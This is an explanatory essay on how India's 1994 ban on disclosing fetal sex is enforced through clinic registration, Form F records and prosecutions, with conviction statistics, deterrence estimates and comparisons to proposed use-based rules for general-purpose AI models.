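# Does banning a use of widely available technology work? India's prenatal sex-determination ban and restrictions on uses of general-purpose AI

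## What does it mean to ban one use of a technology?

Since 1996 Indian law has forbidden doctors to tell expectant parents whether a fetus is male or female. The rule comes from the Pre-Conception and Pre-Natal Diagnostic Techniques Act (PCPNDT Act), which Parliament passed in 1994 and widened in 2003. It is meant to stop parents who want a son from aborting female fetuses. Ultrasound and the other prenatal tests that reveal a fetus's sex stayed legal because doctors need them to monitor pregnancies. The Act is a use ban, a rule that forbids using a technology for one purpose but leaves the technology itself legal.

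An ultrasound scan turns the echoes of high-frequency sound into a picture of the fetus. Doctors use the picture to check growth, position and malformations, and once the pregnancy is far enough along, it usually shows the sex too. Determining the sex requires no extra machine or procedure that an inspector could look for, so the law has to ban disclosing the sex. Section 5(2) of the Act, reprinted in the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *Handbook on Pre-Conception & Pre-Natal Diagnostic Techniques Act, 1994* (2006), bars anyone from communicating the sex to the woman or her relatives "by words, signs or in any other manner", so even a nod is illegal. John (2014), in *Sex Ratios and Gender Biased Sex Selection*, a history for the agency UN Women, cites the lawyer Indira Jaising and two co-authors, who say the law has to prevent a remark "behind closed doors" and that only an official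 in the room could ensure this. The parents want to know the sex and the doctor can earn money by telling them, so neither has much reason to complain.

### Three kinds of rule

A government that objects to how people use a technology can restrict the technology itself, who may have it, or that particular use. In the debate over prenatal tests, Indians argued for all three.

A ban on a technology makes it unlawful for everyone. Women's organisations in India discussed whether to demand such a ban on amniocentesis, in which a doctor uses a needle to draw off some of the fluid around the fetus so that a laboratory can examine the cells in it. The ban would have been simple to enforce in principle, because any laboratory running the test would have been breaking the law.

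A limit on access keeps the technology legal and restricts who may have it. Some members of the parliamentary committee that examined the Indian bill in 1992 wanted to allow prenatal diagnosis in government hospitals only. An inspector would then have had to check whether each provider offering the tests was on a list of government hospitals.

A lawful scan and an unlawful one involve the same doctor, machine and patient, so an inspector enforcing a use ban must prove what the doctor communicated to the patient. Real statutes combine use bans with limits on access. India's Act, for instance, also requires clinics to register, which limits access in support of its use ban.

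A use ban is the hardest rule to enforce, and the main reason to choose it is that the alternatives take away good uses along with the bad one. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff: a restriction can cut legitimate use by more than it cuts misuse. They were writing about AI, but the idea applies equally to ultrasound scanners. On paper, a use ban offers the most favorable tradeoff because it forbids only the misuse. In practice, the tradeoff depends on how far doctors obey the ban.

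### How India arrived at a use ban

The wish for sons has economic and religious roots. A bride's family often pays a large dowry, and she then moves in with her husband's family, where she may become the main carer for his parents. Sons stay, carry on the family name and have usually inherited the property, even though most Indian inheritance laws now forbid discrimination between sons and daughters. Hindu custom also expects a son to perform his parents' last rites. Tong (2022) notes in *India's Sex Ratio at Birth Begins To Normalize*, a study for the Pew Research Center, that these family systems are stronger in the north and west of the country than in the south. Before the 1970s, medicine offered no way for a couple who wanted two children to ensure that at least one was a son.

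Two changes in the 1970s gave Indian parents a way to choose a child's sex before birth. In 1971 Parliament allowed registered practitioners to perform abortions on stated grounds, including failed contraception. In 1974 the All India Institute of Medical Sciences, the leading public research hospital in Delhi, began a survey that used amniocentesis to look for fetal abnormalities. Within a year, John recounts, its doctors could see that the women wanted to know the sex of the fetus and chose abortion in seven out of eight cases when it was female. Sex determination means learning the sex of a fetus by such a test. Sex selection means acting on the wish for a child of one sex, usually by aborting female fetuses. The distinction matters because the Act is meant to prevent sex selection at the earlier step, by banning doctors from disclosing the sex of the fetus.

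The government's first response covered only its own institutions. In 1977 it warned the states against testing for anything except research and sex-linked disorders, and in 1978 it forbade the misuse of amniocentesis in government hospitals and laboratories. Private practitioners in Punjab, Maharashtra and Delhi soon began offering the tests. The lower house of Parliament debated them in July 1982 (Lok Sabha, *Reported Sex Determination Tests*, 1982). Suseela Gopalan, an opposition member, said that clinics in Amritsar had carried out nearly 500 tests in the past year, and that doctors elsewhere were flying fluid samples to Bombay. One clinic advertised its service as relief for couples who needed a male child and as a check on population growth.

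Gopalan wanted the government to allow amniocentesis for genetic disorders, in properly equipped institutions, and to stop its use for sex determination. The health minister, B. Shankaranand, answered that the test "cannot be banned" because doctors had to be able to look for genetic disorders. When the chair suggested that the government could still stop the misuse, he agreed, but it was less clear how it would do so. The Punjab government had told him that the Amritsar hospital carried out only the test and performed no abortions. The test and the abortion could thus happen in different places, and each, seen alone, could pass for ordinary medicine. Dasgupta and Sharma (2021), in *Can Legal Bans on Sex Detection Technology Reduce Gender Discrimination?*, give this separation as one reason it is difficult to prove that a woman ended a pregnancy because of the fetus's sex.

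Ultrasound then made the problem much larger. It spread in India during the 1980s, cost about half as much as amniocentesis, and came in portable versions that could reach villages. It also removed a natural limit on the practice, because a clinic can scan every pregnant patient as part of routine care. A clinic that did a great many amniocenteses invited questions, since the procedure is specialised and somewhat risky.

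Campaigners formed the Forum against Sex Determination and Sex Pre-selection in Bombay in 1985. Around the same time, the doctor Sanjeev Kulkarni contacted 50 gynaecologists in the city, and 42 acknowledged performing sex determination tests. The sample was small, but it suggests that the practice was not limited to a few doctors. Maharashtra, whose capital is Bombay, extended the ban to private clinics in 1988, and the central government introduced a national bill in 1991.

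A committee of both houses spent over a year on that bill and explained its decisions in a report, the Lok Sabha's *The Pre-Natal Diagnostic Techniques (Regulation and Prevention of Misuse) Bill, 1991* (1992). The committee decided against confining prenatal diagnosis to government hospitals, which were already under pressure and might not have been able to serve the whole country. It wrote ultrasound into the bill's definitions but refused to make owners register each machine, partly because the machines had other uses.

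Three members, Geeta Mukherjee, Malini Bhattacharya and Sarla Maheshwari, dissented. They wanted to keep the genetic tests in the government sector, since the tests had few legitimate uses and clinics offering them had multiplied largely to meet the demand for sex determination. Even they did not ask for this restriction on ultrasound, because it served "many diverse medical purposes". They asked instead for strict registration of the equipment and warned that leaving it out would create a loophole. Their reasoning applies well beyond medicine. The more legitimate purposes a technology has, the less able a government is to ban or ration it, and the more it must rely on rules about use. Parliament enacted the law on 20 September 1994, and it took effect in 1996.

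### Counting the girls

There is no reliable record of why women have abortions, so researchers infer sex selection from the numbers of boys and girls. One of their two measures is the sex ratio at birth, which compares newborns. Indian statistics give it as girls per 1,000 boys, while most other countries give boys per 100 girls. Dividing 100,000 by either figure gives the other. Women naturally give birth to about 105 boys per 100 girls, which Indian convention rounds to 950 girls per 1,000 boys. The natural level varies between populations from 103 to 107 boys per 100 girls, but Tong puts India's ratio at 105 in the 1950s and 1960s, before the tests arrived. A ratio of 108 boys per 100 girls corresponds to about 925 girls per 1,000 boys, and 121 to 826. As sex selection spreads, the Indian figure falls and the international figure rises.

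The child sex ratio is the number of girls per 1,000 boys among children aged 0 to 6. It is convenient because India's census has long reported it for every village and town. Nandi and Deolalikar (2013), in *Does a Legal Ban on Sex-Selective Abortions Improve Child Sex Ratios?*, point out that it depends on both the ratio at birth and how many boys and girls die in their first years. Suppose mothers in a district with no sex selection give birth to 950 girls for every 1,000 boys. If 50 of those boys and 70 of those girls die before the age of seven, 880 girls remain for 950 boys, and the child sex ratio is 926. A low ratio can therefore result from neglect of daughters after birth as well as from sex-selective abortion. Including early deaths is also useful, because if a ban leads to the birth of girls whom their parents then neglect, the ratio reflects both the additional births and the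 later deaths.

### From the scanner to the AI model

Older AI systems mostly did one job each, such as sorting mail or reading number plates. A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do many kinds of task. The same model can explain fractions to a child, draft a contract and write software, using largely the same abilities. Leicht observes in *AI Is Not A Product* that the teaching skill and general knowledge that make a model a good tutor could also help a dangerous criminal, and that the two uses are hard to separate. The Indian committee had faced the same difficulty, since one image can show both a fetus's heart and its sex.

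Enforcement depends heavily on how a model reaches its users. A hosted model runs on the servers of the company that provides it, so the provider can keep records of requests, refuse them or close an account. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and run it on their own machine. The company that made it receives none of the requests and cannot recall the copies. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) lists, among measures for governments and companies to consider, a rule against "irreversible" release of weights before anyone has evaluated the model. An ultrasound machine in a private clinic is much more like the downloaded model, because its scans do not pass through the manufacturer before the doctor sees them.

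The same list contains all three kinds of rule: a ban on certain autonomous systems, a requirement for authorisation before anyone may use dangerous capabilities, and prohibitions on whole domains of use, such as the military. The European Union's AI Act already prohibits the use of AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The newsletter Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* pointed out that any user of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can process images from a phone's camera, could in theory point the phone at a colleague and ask how the colleague feels. Nobody has to build an emotion detector, because reading a face is part of a general ability to interpret pictures. Similarly, a prenatal scan reveals the sex of the fetus to a doctor who was looking for something else.

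Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, describe whether to regulate AI models or their uses as a key debate in policy on the most advanced systems. They propose regulating the large companies that develop those systems. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, an article for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues for rules on use because governments have long treated technology this way. No single law governs how companies build computers, and a person who commits a crime with one is liable for it. The firm invests in AI companies, which would mostly prefer rules on use, but the argument should be judged on its merits. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, called regulating a general-purpose model use by use a "losing game of whac-a-mole", at least for the most extreme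 risks, and accepted rules on particular applications for the rest. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) adds that harmful applications can be hard to define clearly, and suggests limiting access where a ban is not feasible.

Much of this argument rests on analogy and prediction. India offers firmer evidence from three decades of banning one use of a cheap, useful technology in a country where many people badly wanted the forbidden result. That is perhaps a more severe test than most AI rules will face. The Act also relies on a feature that only some uses of AI share. As the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare observes in its handbook, parents could kill a newborn daughter without help, but they needed a medical practitioner to learn the sex of a fetus, and the law could threaten that practitioner with punishment. The provider of a hosted AI model is a similar intermediary, but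 with an open-weight model there may be no intermediary. Even where there is one, a doctor's refusal to reveal the sex has little effect if a clinic in the next town will reveal it. When does a use ban change what people do, once they have had the chance to look for another way?

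## How does the Indian law forbid a use while keeping the machine legal?

Officials cannot watch every scan, so India's Parliament wrote rules they can check afterwards. These rules make up most of the Act and cover the clinic, the machine, its operator, the reason for the scan and the record of it.

### A lawful scan, step by step

A private clinic may use ultrasound to check where a pregnant woman's placenta lies, but its owner must first register with the Appropriate Authority. This official, usually a district health officer, licenses clinics and brings cases under the Act. According to the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's handbook, the owner swears an affidavit that nobody at the clinic will test for the sex of a fetus or disclose it. The authority inspects the premises, consults an advisory committee that includes doctors, a lawyer and social workers, and has 90 days to decide.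 The certificate lasts five years, and the owner must display it with a notice in English and the local language that the law prohibits disclosing the sex.

The certificate also records the clinic's ultrasound machines, including portable ones. Anyone who has a machine must register, even if it is still in its packing. A van with a scanner inside counts as a clinic. A doctor, even one who works for free, may not scan a patient at home unless the home is a registered facility. Sellers may supply only registered buyers. They must get an affidavit from each buyer that nobody will use the machine to detect fetal sex, and every three months they must send the state and central governments a list of their customers.

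Only gynaecologists, radiologists and other doctors trained in ultrasound may perform scans. Since 2012 a doctor may scan at no more than two facilities within a district, and each clinic must tell the authority the doctor's hours and give 30 days' notice of any new employee, address or machine, according to the Supreme Court of India's *Federation of Obstetrics and Gynecological Societies of India v. Union of India* (2019). LiveLaw's *PC-PNDT Rules Don't Bar Doctor From Conducting Ultrasound At Clinics* (2026) reports that the Orissa High Court decided in August 2026 that the rules do not stop a radiologist from working at clinics in two different districts.

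The doctor also needs a permitted reason. Section 4 of the Act allows prenatal diagnosis only to look for listed problems, such as chromosomal disorders and malformations. It also requires a ground for suspicion, such as the woman being over 35, having had two miscarriages or having a family history of genetic disease. The government lists 23 permitted reasons for an ultrasound, including dating the pregnancy, checking the fetus's growth and locating the placenta. The list blocks little ordinary care because it covers most of an obstetrician's reasons for a scan. A doctor may check the fetus's sex only to diagnose diseases such as haemophilia, which mainly affect boys. A patient's request is not a valid reason for a scan.

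The doctor then completes Form F, the record the clinic must keep for every scan of a pregnant woman. The Supreme Court of India's *Dr. Ramesh v. State of Maharashtra & Anr* (2026) reprints the current version. The doctor enters the woman's name, age, address and weeks of pregnancy, her husband's or father's name, the doctor who referred her, the reason for the scan and the result. The doctor also enters the number and ages of her living sons and daughters. An inspector can use these details, which are not needed to locate the placenta, to see which patients had the strongest motive to ask about the fetus's sex.

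The woman signs a declaration that she does not want to know the sex of her fetus. The doctor signs one stating that he or she has "neither detected nor disclosed" it, so the doctor denies finding out the sex as well as revealing it.

During the scan, the duty not to reveal the sex also covers hints. In the Ministry's examples, one doctor tells the father it is time to celebrate and asks for a packet of sweets, and another raises his left eyebrow for a boy and his right for a girl. A third tells every patient that she is carrying a girl, and his wife performs the abortions the next day. He has committed fraud as well as broken the Act.

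By the fifth of each month, the clinic must send the authority a report on every pregnancy-related procedure it carried out the previous month. The clinic must keep the forms for two years, or until any court case ends. The reports cover only the scans that doctors chose to record, so an illegal test appears in them only if the doctor wrote it up as a lawful one.

### Who can be punished

A doctor, clinic owner or employee who breaks any provision of the Act faces up to three years in prison and a fine of up to 10,000 rupees (about 100 US dollars). A second conviction raises the maximum to five years and 50,000 rupees. The fine is small compared with what an illegal test can earn. In one 2015 case, a middleman asked for 25,000 rupees. The threat to the doctor's licence is more serious. The state medical council can suspend a doctor once a court has framed charges, before any finding of guilt.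 A first conviction removes the doctor from the register for five years, and a second does so permanently.

Anyone who seeks a test for sex selection faces the same prison terms as the doctor and a first-offence fine of up to 50,000 rupees, five times the doctor's. If a pregnant woman has had an illegal test, the court must presume that her husband or another relative compelled her, unless the relative proves otherwise. A woman who was compelled commits no offence, but if the relative proves that she chose freely, she can be punished too. The presumption suits a family system in which a wife lives among her husband's relatives and may have little say. It also lets her testify without incriminating herself, although she would be incriminating her husband.

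The Ministry lists selling a scanner to an unregistered clinic among the acts that carry up to three years in prison. If a company commits the offence, the managers responsible are guilty unless they show that they did not know of it or took proper care to prevent it. Advertising sex determination in any medium, including the internet, carries the same maximum sentence, and this provision later led to court cases involving search engines. One of the Ministry's examples of an illegal advertisement is "Spend Rs.5000 now and save Rs.5 lakhs later". Five lakhs is 500,000 rupees, and the slogan presumably refers to a daughter's dowry.

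The Appropriate Authority licenses clinics, inspects them and can prosecute their doctors. It can summon witnesses, demand documents, search a clinic, seize its records and seal its machines. It can also suspend a clinic's registration without warning if it gives written reasons why the public interest requires this, and the clinic then has 30 days to appeal. A court can take up a case only on a complaint from the authority, an officer authorised to act, or a member of the public who has given the authority 15 days' notice.

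The role of the police was less clear, because the Act also makes every offence "cognizable", which normally means that officers can arrest without a warrant. In August 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the police cannot ordinarily open and investigate these cases (Open Magazine, *No FIR in Sex Determination Cases*; Business Standard, *Police can't probe PCPNDT Act offences, designated authorities must*, 2026). The ruling leaves investigation largely to health officials, who know more about medicine than the police but have far less experience investigating crime.

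### What the 2003 amendments added

The Act's enforcement system was much smaller at first. In 2000 the Centre for Enquiry into Health and Allied Themes (CEHAT), an Indian health research organisation, brought a public-interest case to the Supreme Court, CEHAT v. Union of India. In an interim order of 2001, the judges observed that five years after the Act came into force, neither the central government nor the states were, to a large extent, implementing it. They told the Act's central supervisory board to collect quarterly reports from every state on the clinics it had surveyed and registered, its action against unregistered clinics and the complaints it had received.

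The judges also said that the Act needed amending, and Parliament's changes took effect in early 2003, after the case had begun to expose how little the states were doing. The changes extended the ban to techniques for choosing a child's sex before conception, which is why the Act's name now begins with "Pre-Conception". They restricted sales of scanners to registered buyers, created supervisory boards in the states, raised the penalties and gave the authorities stronger powers to search clinics and seal machines. They also required anyone who scans a pregnant woman to keep a complete record. The changes included most of the controls on equipment that the three dissenters on the 1992 committee had asked for.

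Campaigners kept returning to court to get the Act enforced. The Voluntary Health Association of Punjab petitioned in 2006 for wide-ranging orders on implementation. The Supreme Court closed the case only in November 2026, because of amendments made since then, according to Anjum (2026), in *Supreme Court Disposes Of 2006 Plea Seeking Better Implementation Of PC&PNDT Act*.

### Why paperwork became the main offence

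The duty to keep records came with a legal presumption, at the end of section 4(3), that has shaped enforcement ever since. Any "deficiency or inaccuracy" in the record of an ultrasound scan counts as a breach of section 5 or section 6 unless the person who did the scan proves otherwise. Section 5 includes the ban on disclosing the sex of the fetus, and section 6 bans testing for it. So a doctor who leaves part of Form F blank is presumed to have done something the Act exists to prevent.

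The High Court of Gujarat explained how the presumption works in a judgment that the Supreme Court of India quoted with approval in 2019. The prosecutor must first prove that the record is incomplete or wrong. That raises the presumption, which the doctor can rebut by showing that he or she neither tested for the sex nor disclosed it. The complaint need not allege that the doctor did either. The Gujarat judges accepted that this burden seemed heavy, but thought it justified because the Act would probably fail if doctors could ignore its procedures.

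The presumption makes up for the lack of a witness, since the doctor and parents are "hand in glove", as the government told the Supreme Court. An inspector can show a court that a form is missing.

The 2015 case shows how the substitution works. It began in Gurugram, near Delhi, with a decoy operation, in which a pregnant volunteer asks for an illegal test. The Supreme Court Observer's *Validity of Evidence Collected in an Unlawful Search* (2026) reports the allegation that a middleman took 25,000 rupees in marked notes and drove the volunteer to a clinic, promising that the radiologist would sign no Form F and enter nothing in the register. Officials following the car allegedly found the notes on the middleman. According to the radiologist's lawyer, both women involved in the operation later denied that the radiologist had told them the sex of the fetus, and the only allegation left was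 that he had not completed the forms and registers.

The radiologist also objected that one member of a three-member authority had ordered the raid alone. In February 2026 the Supreme Court accepted that the raid was flawed but let the prosecution continue and use evidence from the search, according to the legal news site Verdictum. The judges expressed no view on whether he was guilty. If the allegations are true, the missing paperwork was part of the plan, and he would have escaped conviction under a law that required proof of disclosure.

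Most accused doctors say their cases are nothing like that. In 2017 the Federation of Obstetric and Gynaecological Societies of India argued before the Supreme Court that more than 60 per cent of cases under the Act concerned records. It said its members had been prosecuted over an incomplete address, a missing date, "NA" written for "not applicable", a faded notice board and a picture of the deities Radha and Krishna in the scanning room (presumably because a doctor could point to one or the other to signal the sex). The Act set the same punishment for these slips as for revealing the sex. The federation asked the Court to separate record-keeping errors from sex determination, stop the suspension of doctors before conviction and require authorities to give notice before acting. The Indian Medical Association had complained in an earlier petition that such wide powers also encouraged officials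 to demand bribes, but the Court had declined to intervene.

The Court rejected the federation's case too, in May 2019. It reasoned mainly that the entries on Form F are conditions for a lawful scan. Section 4 permits a scan only for certain reasons, so a doctor who records no reason has not shown that there was one, and the inspector has "no other barometer" to judge by. The judges went through the form entry by entry to show that the name, address and weeks of pregnancy each help to identify the patient or test the stated reason.

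They also relied on an example from the government's lawyer. A hospital in Panipat, in the northern state of Haryana, had failed to report its fertility treatments despite thirteen reminders. Inspectors found that it had given in-vitro fertilisation to women who already had several daughters, including one who had eight. Some forms had wrong telephone numbers or no proof of identity, and consent forms were missing signatures. The authority had filed a complaint, but the judgment mentions no verdict, so the example doesn't prove that the hospital selected for sex. It does show that records can contain useful clues, such as the numbers of daughters and past abortions, though inspectors could see those only because the staff had filled in that part of the form.

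The judges answered the complaint that officials abused their powers by saying that misuse of a law is not a reason to strike it down, and that doctors could appeal. They considered the restrictions proportionate to the harm, citing a United Nations estimate that sex-selective abortion had prevented the births of about 460,000 girls a year in India between 2001 and 2012. They called a failure to keep records a "springboard" for the abortion of female fetuses and held that every part of Form F is mandatory.

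The argument is strongest when the blank hides the reason for the scan or the patient's identity. It is much weaker for an abbreviation or a faded notice, which give an inspector no reason to suspect anything. The judges still treated an unfilled form as "dishonest, fraudulent", and added that a doctor who could not understand it was unfit for the profession. But the rules are evidently easier to misread than they allowed, because they wrote in the same judgment that a woman under 35 cannot have the test, although section 4 lists age as only one of several alternative grounds.

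Records are an imperfect stand-in for the offence, because a doctor who reveals the sex of a fetus can still fill in Form F perfectly, while an honest but overworked doctor may leave a gap. Section 4(3) applies the same presumption to a scan with no record at all, which is good evidence that something was wrong, and to a small error in an otherwise complete record, which is poor evidence.

The question returned to the Supreme Court of India in June 2026, in the case of Ramesh, a doctor in Maharashtra. In March 2016 officials had suspended his ultrasound centre and seized his machine over defects in his records, and a magistrate had summoned him that June. Shrivastava (2026) recounts in *'Patriarchal Preference For Male Child Continues'* that he argued the blanks in Form F were technical and inadvertent. He had earlier blamed the hospital staff, saying it was their job to keep the records.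 The judges held that the 2019 decision had settled the importance of the form. They acknowledged that India's sex ratio at birth had improved, but it was still below the natural level, and they refused to overlook infractions.

The court decided only that the magistrate was right to send the case forward, not that Ramesh had committed an offence. A trial court must now consider how serious the gaps were. By the time of the judgment, he had his machine and his registration back, but he had spent ten years under prosecution without a trial. For a doctor whose mistakes were innocent, that delay may be a heavier punishment than any a court would impose.

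Elsewhere in health law, the government has moved towards the distinction the doctors wanted. A 2026 bill replaces imprisonment with monetary penalties for minor violations of the Drugs and Cosmetics Act, according to NDTV's *Jan Vishwas Bill Amendments Decriminalise Minor Violations Across Key Health Laws*. A similar change here would still require doctors to keep records but reserve prison for those who hid a scan or falsified its purpose. Someone would also have to decide which gaps in the records were innocent, a judgment the authorities don't have to make under the current presumption.

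### What the rules cost lawful medicine

The Act regulates any scanner that could show the sex of a fetus, whatever the doctor uses it for. A doctor who buys one to look for breast cancer must first register with the district as a genetic clinic or imaging centre, according to the Indian study site SuperKalam's (2026) summary of an article in The Hindu newspaper. The article argued that the law holds back portable ultrasound, which is useful mainly because a health worker can carry it to the patient. A registered van may travel, and a hospital can move its own registered machine from bed to bed, but a nurse with a pocket scanner cannot simply go from house to house. This most affects people who live far from a radiologist.

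Vajiram & Ravi's *PCPNDT Act Reform* describes a pilot study in which people with minimal training scanned breasts with portable devices and an AI system analysed the scans. The system flagged every confirmed cancer. The pilot weakens the assumption that only a specialist can produce a useful scan, though it cannot show how well the approach would work across Indian villages. Some of these systems can issue a report without storing or displaying a full image, so the person holding the probe might never see anything to disclose.

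Limits on who may scan also reduce the supply of ordinary pregnancy scans. Until 2026, doctors in the state of Bihar who held only the basic medical degree could not perform ultrasound, according to Medical Dialogues' *Bihar allows MBBS doctors to perform ultrasound after special 6-month training*. The state now allows them to after 300 hours of training. When an authority seals a machine over a record-keeping error, every patient who depended on it loses access. The federation made this point in 2019, with affidavits from individual doctors. The affidavits show that prosecutions for such errors happen, but not how many women went without a scan.

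The effect on legal abortion is harder to measure. The Ministry's handbook encourages the authorities to check abortion records for signs of sex selection, such as a doctor who refers an unusual number of cases or keeps giving the same reason. It focuses on abortions after the twelfth week, since ultrasound reveals the sex only later in pregnancy. Clinics send weekly abortion figures to the district's Chief Medical Officer, who may also be the Appropriate Authority. A doctor who receives a lawful request for a second-trimester abortion therefore has a reason to hesitate, especially if the woman already has daughters, and refusing carries little legal risk.

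Defenders of the rules reply that sex determination depends on the same portable machines and lightly trained operators that reformers want to deregulate. Mishra and Jain found in *Online tech sales fuel sex-selective abortions in India* that unregulated online sales of portable scanners were supplying covert testing networks. The government argued in 2019 that the right to practise a profession is not absolute, and that without complete records doctors could keep determining sex under the guise of ordinary diagnosis. It had simplified Form F in 2014, and the Ministry believed that a doctor who follows the law and does the paperwork "can have no fear".

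That reply is convincing about registration and about recording each scan, which take an honest clinic some time and make secret testing riskier. It is less convincing as a defense of prison for a clerical error, or of the need to register as a genetic clinic in order to examine breasts. Equipment makers may be able to ease the conflict. The Association of Healthcare Providers of India, a hospital group, has asked them to develop software that stops scanners from revealing the sex of the fetus, according to ThePrint's *Pre-Conception and Pre-Natal Diagnostic Techniques Act*. If the software worked and nobody could switch it off, it would enforce part of the ban, and officials would have less reason to treat Form F as evidence of a crime.

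## How often are offenders caught and convicted?

By July 2023, twenty-seven years after the Act took effect, Indian courts had recorded 713 convictions under it, and 3,563 cases had been reported. State medical councils had suspended the licences of 145 convicted doctors. Medical Dialogues reported these figures from a meeting of the Act's Central Supervisory Board. In March 2015 the totals were 2,048 cases and 271 convictions, so well over half of the convictions came in the eight years after that.

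These numbers are small compared with the number of places where an offence could happen. States had registered 26,199 clinics and other users of ultrasound by 2005, according to a parliamentary record on the legal database Indian Kanoon, and about 50,700 roughly a decade later. By then they had filed about 2,000 court cases in total under the law, or one for every 25 registered users.

### What the official totals count

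The reported case totals are inconsistent. The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *Sex Determination Tests* (2020), an answer to the upper house of Parliament, gives 4,641 cases filed by March 2020, about a thousand more than the Ministry's total for 2023. A running total cannot fall, so either the states changed what they counted or one of the figures is wrong. The conviction totals do rise over time, from 449 by the end of 2017, according to Medical Dialogues, to 607 by March 2020 and 713 by July 2023.

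There was one conviction for every five cases (713 out of 3,563), but many of those cases had not ended. Of the 4,641 cases in the 2020 answer, courts had finished 1,534 and 3,107 were still pending. If each conviction closed one case, courts convicted in about 40 per cent of the cases they finished.

Few convictions lead to a doctor losing a licence. ThePrint's *145 doctors have lost licences since 1994 ban on pre-natal sex selection* shows that 142 of those suspensions date from before April 2020. Over the next three years, courts handed down 106 more convictions but medical councils suspended only three doctors, although the Act requires a council to strike off a doctor after a first conviction. Some of the people convicted were presumably middlemen or clinic owners with no licence to lose, and some doctors may have appealed, but these explanations would have to apply to many of those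 convicted to account for the gap.

The totals also mix very different offences, and only a small share of the cases are for telling someone the sex of a fetus. States registered 94 such cases in the financial year 2017–18, 114 in 2018–19 and 30 in 2019–20. The latest national figures, which the government presented in August 2026, are 53 cases in 2023, 48 in 2024 and 83 in 2025, according to Kashmir Life's *Jammu Kashmir Records 4 Girl-Child Victims in Reported Foeticide Cases in 2024*. Haryana, with about two per cent of India's people, registered 64 of the 83 cases in 2025.

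In October 2025 the health minister told the Central Supervisory Board that inspections and the settlement of court cases were improving, but the Press Information Bureau's *Union Health Minister Shri J P Nadda convenes 31st Meeting* (2025) gives no new totals.

### Which states bring cases

In February 2024 the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare gave the lower house of Parliament state-by-state figures for three years, including the year then in progress. They add up to 615 cases and 82 convictions.

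| State or territory | Cases registered | Convictions |
|---|---|---|
| Rajasthan | 158 | 3 |
| Uttar Pradesh | 96 | 27 |
| Haryana | 95 | 12 |
| Bihar | 70 | 0 |
| Uttarakhand | 39 | 0 |
| Delhi | 38 | 2 (over five years) |
| Punjab | 23 | 4 (over five years) |
| Maharashtra | 15 | 5 (over five years) |
| Gujarat | 4 | 9 |
| Odisha | 3 | 9 |
| Eleven others with at least one case | 74 | 11 |
| Fifteen others | 0 | 0 |

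Gujarat and Odisha have more convictions than cases because courts were deciding prosecutions from earlier years. Most of Rajasthan's 158 cases were probably still waiting for a verdict, so its three convictions do not mean that 155 cases failed.

Four states brought two-thirds of the cases, and fifteen states and territories brought none. In some of the fifteen there may have been little to prosecute. Meghalaya and Mizoram recorded 974 and 972 girls per 1,000 boys among births registered in 2024, both above the natural level, according to IAS Parliament's *Latest Civil Registration Data of India* (2026). But Nagaland registered no cases even though its ratio, 865, was the joint lowest in the country. Either its birth register is unreliable or nobody there is looking for offenders.

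### One case for every 2,100 missing girls

To judge whether 615 cases is many or few, one needs the number of offences. The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare has told Parliament that it keeps no central count of sex determination tests, so the only way in is through the births. The shortfall from the natural ratio of 950 gives a rough count of the girls missing because of sex selection:

boys born = registered births × 1,000 ÷ (1,000 + observed ratio)

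missing girls = boys born × (950 − observed ratio) ÷ 1,000

Indian families registered 25.47 million births in 2024. At the observed ratio of 917 girls per 1,000 boys, 13.29 million of those babies were boys. A shortfall of 33 girls per 1,000 boys means about 440,000 girls are missing from that year's births. The 615 cases average about 205 a year, or one for every 2,100 missing girls.

Roughly half of all tests show a boy, and the pregnancy continues, so there are about two tests for each missing girl. That makes some 880,000 tests a year, with one case for every 4,300 tests. There were 82 convictions in three years, or one for every 32,000 tests.

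The estimate depends on the natural sex ratio, which ranges from 935 to 971 girls per 1,000 boys across populations. With a ratio of 935, the number of missing girls falls to about 235,000 and the figure of 2,100 falls to 1,100. With a ratio of 971, they rise to about 715,000 and 3,500. India's ratio before the tests arrived was close to 950, so the middle estimate is the most plausible.

Birth records are a second source of uncertainty, because if parents register sons more promptly than daughters, some of the missing girls are alive but unrecorded. This effect is probably small now, since officials put birth registration at 99.1 per cent and the government's separate sample survey found almost the same ratio for 2022–24, 918 girls per 1,000 boys. Some state figures are still odd, such as Arunachal Pradesh's 1,050 girls per 1,000 boys, which is hard to explain except as a quirk of registration.

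The cases and the births also come from slightly different years. A more serious problem is that the 615 cases include doctors who left a form incomplete but never disclosed the sex of a fetus. Counting only the 48 disclosure cases in 2024, there was about one case for every 9,000 missing girls. Two tests per missing girl is also a minimum, because some parents continue the pregnancy after learning they are expecting a girl. Most of these corrections make enforcement look weaker.

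The estimate cannot measure how many tests the law prevented, because it counts the girls who are missing despite the ban. A law that deterred nine in ten doctors could produce the same ratio of cases to missing girls as a law that deterred none.

### What a doctor risks

Economists usually describe deterrence as a product:

expected penalty = chance of punishment × size of the penalty

Someone who cares only about money will break the law when the gain exceeds the expected penalty. Suppose a conviction takes a doctor off the register for five years and costs them 10 million rupees in lost earnings, at two million a year. At one conviction for every 32,000 tests, the expected penalty is about 310 rupees per test. The middleman in the 2015 Gurugram case asked for 25,000 rupees. Even if the doctor kept only a tenth of that, the 2,500 rupees would exceed the expected penalty. For the expected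 penalty to match the full price, a conviction would have to cost the doctor 800 million rupees, more than any court could plausibly take. Doubling the fine and the sentence would barely change this result.

The calculation understates the risk to doctors, because a doctor who sells tests rarely sells just one. Suppose a doctor performs 200 a year and cases are spread evenly across all doctors who test. The chance of facing a case is then about 5 per cent in any year and nearly 40 per cent over a decade, though the chance of being convicted over that decade is only about 6 per cent. The risk would be lower for more careful doctors.

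It also leaves out the harm a doctor can suffer before any verdict from a sealed machine, a suspended registration or a prosecution as long as Ramesh's. The full expected penalty includes each of these harms, weighted by its probability. Convictions are so rare that most of the Act's deterrence must come from these earlier steps, which also fall on doctors whom a court may later acquit.

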